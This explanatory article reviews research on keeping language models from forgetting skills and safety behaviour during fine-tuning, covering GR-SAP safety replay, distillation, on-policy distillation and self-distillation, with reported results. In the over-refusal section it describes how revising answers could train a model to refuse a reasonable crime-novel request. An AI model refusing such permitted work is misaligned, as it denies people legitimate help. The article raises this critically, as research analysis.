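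Most of the gain on Llama3 therefore came from new supervision rather than the model's memory. WildGuard classified answers as safe or unsafe, and Llama3 learned to refuse requests it had previously answered. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, ordinary replay of WildJailbreak's stored answers changed Mistral similarly.

However, the comparison between removing and revising answers doesn't isolate the value of a corrected answer. Removing an answer also removes the request that prompted it, so the model isn't trained on the hardest cases. Revision keeps these requests and gives them far more weight than they had in the raw data, because revised answers can make up half of the synthetic examples.

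WildGuard also judged the final test answers, so the models may have learned its particular standards as well as safer behaviour in general. The original Mistral model had an average harmful score of 37.25% under WildGuard and 23.60% under Llama-Guard-3-8B on the same datasets. Fang and colleagues compared the two judges on the models before fine-tuning but did not report Llama-Guard's scores for the models trained with GR-SAP.

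### Over-refusal and larger mixtures

Fang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, a serious omission for a method that adds so many refusals. In one of their examples of an unsafe answer, Llama3 had generated a request for a vivid description of a murder scene for a crime novel, and then agreed to write it. Many people would consider this request reasonable, but revising the answer would teach the model to refuse it.

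Accuracy on the new tasks can't reveal this problem, because mathematics problems and medical exams rarely sound dangerous. Accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point, except with Mistral. With GR-SAP, Mistral averaged 73.1% on the pronoun task, down from 82.4% without safety data, and 52.7% on the medical exam, down from 56.9%. Both GR-SAP results varied a lot between runs.

More synthetic data did not make the models safer either. After training on one set of mathematics problems, Llama3 gave unsafe answers to 0.86% of the WildJailbreak requests with a 10% mixture of synthetic data and 8.07% with a 30% mixture. After training on the other set, the same increase in synthetic data raised the rate from 0.62% to 4.54%.

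Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra synthetic data add noise that blurs the boundary between safe and unsafe requests. Another possible cause is a shortage of revised answers. The first mathematics task used 7,168 training examples, so a balanced 10% mixture needs about 360 revised answers and a balanced 30% mixture about 1,075. If there weren't enough, answers that WildGuard had accepted would have filled the gap, and some of those may have been partly compliant. Reporting the number of revised answers at each ratio would help distinguish these explanations.

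### Distillation as a form of replay

Training on text generated by an earlier version of a model is closely related to distillation from that version. *Forgetting in Language Models* gives the derivation. If x is text from the old model, the divergence of the new model from the old one is

KL(old ‖ new) = E[log p_old(x) − log p_new(x)]

The first term inside the average doesn't depend on the new model's weights, so minimising the divergence is the same as minimising the average of −log p_new(x), the ordinary training loss on the generated text.

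Training on the old model's sampled answers is equivalent to distillation only on average. Suppose the old model refuses a certain request 90% of the time. Distillation can use that probability directly as its target, whereas a single sampled answer is either a refusal or a compliant reply. Ordinary training treats that answer as entirely correct, so about one sample in ten trains the model towards complying. This randomness matters when the set of examples is small, which is one reason to store or recompute the old model's probabilities, as DER and SafeGrad do.

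The source of the text matters less for distillation than for ordinary training. In the Verilog experiment, the researchers had no access to Llama's pretraining data, so they used text from OLMo 3's. Distillation, which penalized changes in the model's probabilities, worked well with this substitute. Ordinary training on it caused more forgetting than plain fine-tuning, probably because the model had to learn an unfamiliar mixture of text.

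The researchers generated text from the model by giving it only the marker that begins a document. The output included the title of a medical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and the start of a Python program. This text was well suited to protecting general knowledge, which is what they tested. But a random sample of such documents would probably contain few refusals, so protecting safety is likely to require a targeted prompt like GR-SAP's.

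Self-generated data can't make up for a network's lack of spare capacity. The researchers trained a model with only 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, far more than is usual for its size, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. It could not improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, however strongly they weighted the replay penalty. A similar model with much less pretraining could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. Extra replay in the first model only shifted the balance between the two languages, as in the one-weight example from the first section.

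### Restoring instruction following with on-policy distillation

In ordinary distillation, the student model learns from text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher grades it. The student's own mistakes therefore appear in the training material. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* described how to use this to repair a model after fine-tuning, with the model's earlier version as the teacher:

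1. The fine-tuned model answers a set of general prompts.
2. The earlier version reads each answer and computes how likely it would have been to produce each token at that point.
3. Training makes tokens less likely if the fine-tuned model gave them a higher probability than the earlier version did, and more likely if it gave them a lower one.

This reduces the reverse KL divergence, which is the average of log p_new − log p_old over the new model's own text. For example, if the fine-tuned model starts to comply with probability 0.5 and the earlier version did so with probability 0.1, the penalty for complying is log(0.5/0.1), or about 1.6. The corresponding probabilities of refusing are 0.5 and 0.9, which give a penalty of about −0.6, so training encourages refusal.

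Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested the method on an assistant that had to learn the company's internal documents. The assistant started as Qwen3-8B, which could already follow instructions. The company couldn't get the model's original training data, so it had the model answer prompts from a public chat dataset and mixed the answers with the documents for training. IFEval again measures instruction following.

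| Training | Questions about company documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B) | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat answers | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Mixing in the model's own answers prevented most of the loss, and distillation recovered most of the rest without losing the new knowledge. The chat answers preserved the model's behaviour better when they came from Qwen3-8B itself than from the larger Qwen3-32B. A stronger model's answers can be better but still make worse replay data, because they train the smaller model towards different behaviour.

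### Self-distillation while learning the new task

Repairing a model takes an extra stage of training, and it assumes that the damage is reversible. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tried to prevent most of the damage instead. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses the same model in two roles. As the student, it sees only a question. As the teacher, it also sees an expert's answer to that question, and the prompt asks it to respond in its own way. Training works as follows:

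1. The student answers the question.
2. The teacher computes its probabilities for every token in that answer.
3. The student's weights change to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move a small part of the way towards the student's.

The teacher draws the content of its response from the expert's answer, but its wording stays close to what the model would have produced without it. On a task of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples without demonstrations and all of them with one. This teacher was also about half as far from the original model as a model trained directly on the experts' answers, by a measure based on KL divergence.

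The researchers compared SDFT with plain fine-tuning, and with plain fine-tuning followed by on-policy distillation from the original model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on science questions, tool use and medical questions. Each cell gives the score on the new task, followed by the IFEval score.

| Method | Science | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 / 74.3 | 42.9 / 74.3 | 30.1 / 74.3 |
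| Plain fine-tuning | 66.2 / 35.3 | 63.2 / 49.8 | 35.5 / 56.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning, then distillation | 66.0 / 52.9 | 63.1 / 59.1 | 35.6 / 67.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 66.8 | 70.6 / 71.9 | 40.2 / 72.3 |

SDFT did better on every new task and preserved more of the model's ability to follow instructions. Later distillation recovered only 38% to 62% of the drop in IFEval score here. Thinking Machines Lab had come closer to full recovery, but its document training had already included rehearsal on chat answers, so there was less to recover.

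SDFT needs no old data but, like Learning without Forgetting, it gives the model no practice on old inputs. Shenfeld and colleagues tested knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following, but not whether the model still refused harmful requests. Training on chemistry questions may preserve a model's general style of answering but not its refusals.

The method also took about four times as long as plain fine-tuning, and it depends on the model's ability to learn from a demonstration in its prompt. On the science questions, SDFT did worse than plain fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model but seven points better with a 14-billion-weight model. Students sometimes copied unsuitable phrases from their teachers, such as beginning an answer with "Based on the text" when there was no text. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss suppressed this. Refusals in some models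 depend heavily on those tokens, so the effect of this adjustment on safety is worth checking.

### Repeating the cycle

Researchers have long worried that errors would build up in generative replay as each generator learned from the output of the previous one. In *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025) report that popular generative models collapse when repeatedly trained on synthetic data. Based on a statistical analysis, they attribute this danger to the bias and variance that synthetic data add to the training objective.

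Small language models can avoid forgetting simple tasks by rehearsing examples they generate themselves. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, a model with 2 million weights learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding numbers but keeping only the last three digits of the result. Before each new task, the researchers used the latest model to generate new examples of the earlier tasks. This eliminated forgetting, but the examples were short and followed rigid patterns, like the easy cases in early image experiments.

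The ten-task experiment by Huang, Cui and colleagues was longer and more realistic, but it avoided most of the repeated copying. The unchanged original model wrote the requests every time, and the researchers kept each set of synthetic examples instead of regenerating it, so examples from the first task were still first-generation copies when the tenth task began. The low forgetting shows that synthetic examples can work over many tasks, but it leaves open whether a model can safely copy its own copies.

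*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) uses a procedure closer to the classical one. Before each new task, the latest model generates 300 passages from a single starting token, with no information about earlier tasks. Sampling excludes the least likely tokens, so rare material could gradually disappear. A high temperature partly counteracts this by making less likely tokens more common.

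Self-distillation carries a similar risk, because the teacher can absorb the student's errors and pass them back. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on their three tasks in sequence, SDFT preserved the earlier skills, while plain fine-tuning repeatedly lost them. However, in *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got much worse results over four subjects with a related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) explains that SDPO's teacher receives feedback such as error messages, whereas SDFT's receives a correct answer.

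Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. With a teacher whose weights stayed fixed, the mathematics score rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage but fell back to 34.4% by the end. The final tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the original model. When the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's at every step, the model collapsed after the third stage and its scores stayed near zero.

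A moving teacher can amplify small faults. If the student starts formatting its answers oddly, the teacher gradually picks up the same formatting and then rewards the student for it on every token. A teacher that moves 5% of the way toward the student at each step covers about 40% of the distance to a fixed student in ten steps. In training on mathematics alone, this teacher produced an average score of 65.3% across five tests, below the model's 67.4% before training. Moving the teacher 40% of the way once every ten steps, and keeping it fixed in between, raised the average to 71.8%.

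But this loop alone can't explain the fixed teacher's poor results over four subjects. Training on coding questions gave the model no practice at using tools, so little prevented the new updates from damaging that skill. GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewards whole answers instead of grading every token, improved the model's mathematics more slowly but left it better than the original in every category after all four stages.

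None of these experiments repeated the cycle with safety data, and Fang and colleagues tested GR-SAP for only one round of fine-tuning at a time. A company that fine-tunes the same model repeatedly could avoid much of the copying problem by reusing its first set of synthetic examples. This is harder when one company fine-tunes a model and releases only the weights, because the next company has to generate its examples from the altered model. If both used raw answers, any unsafe behaviour that the first round added to Llama3 would become part of the second round's replay data.
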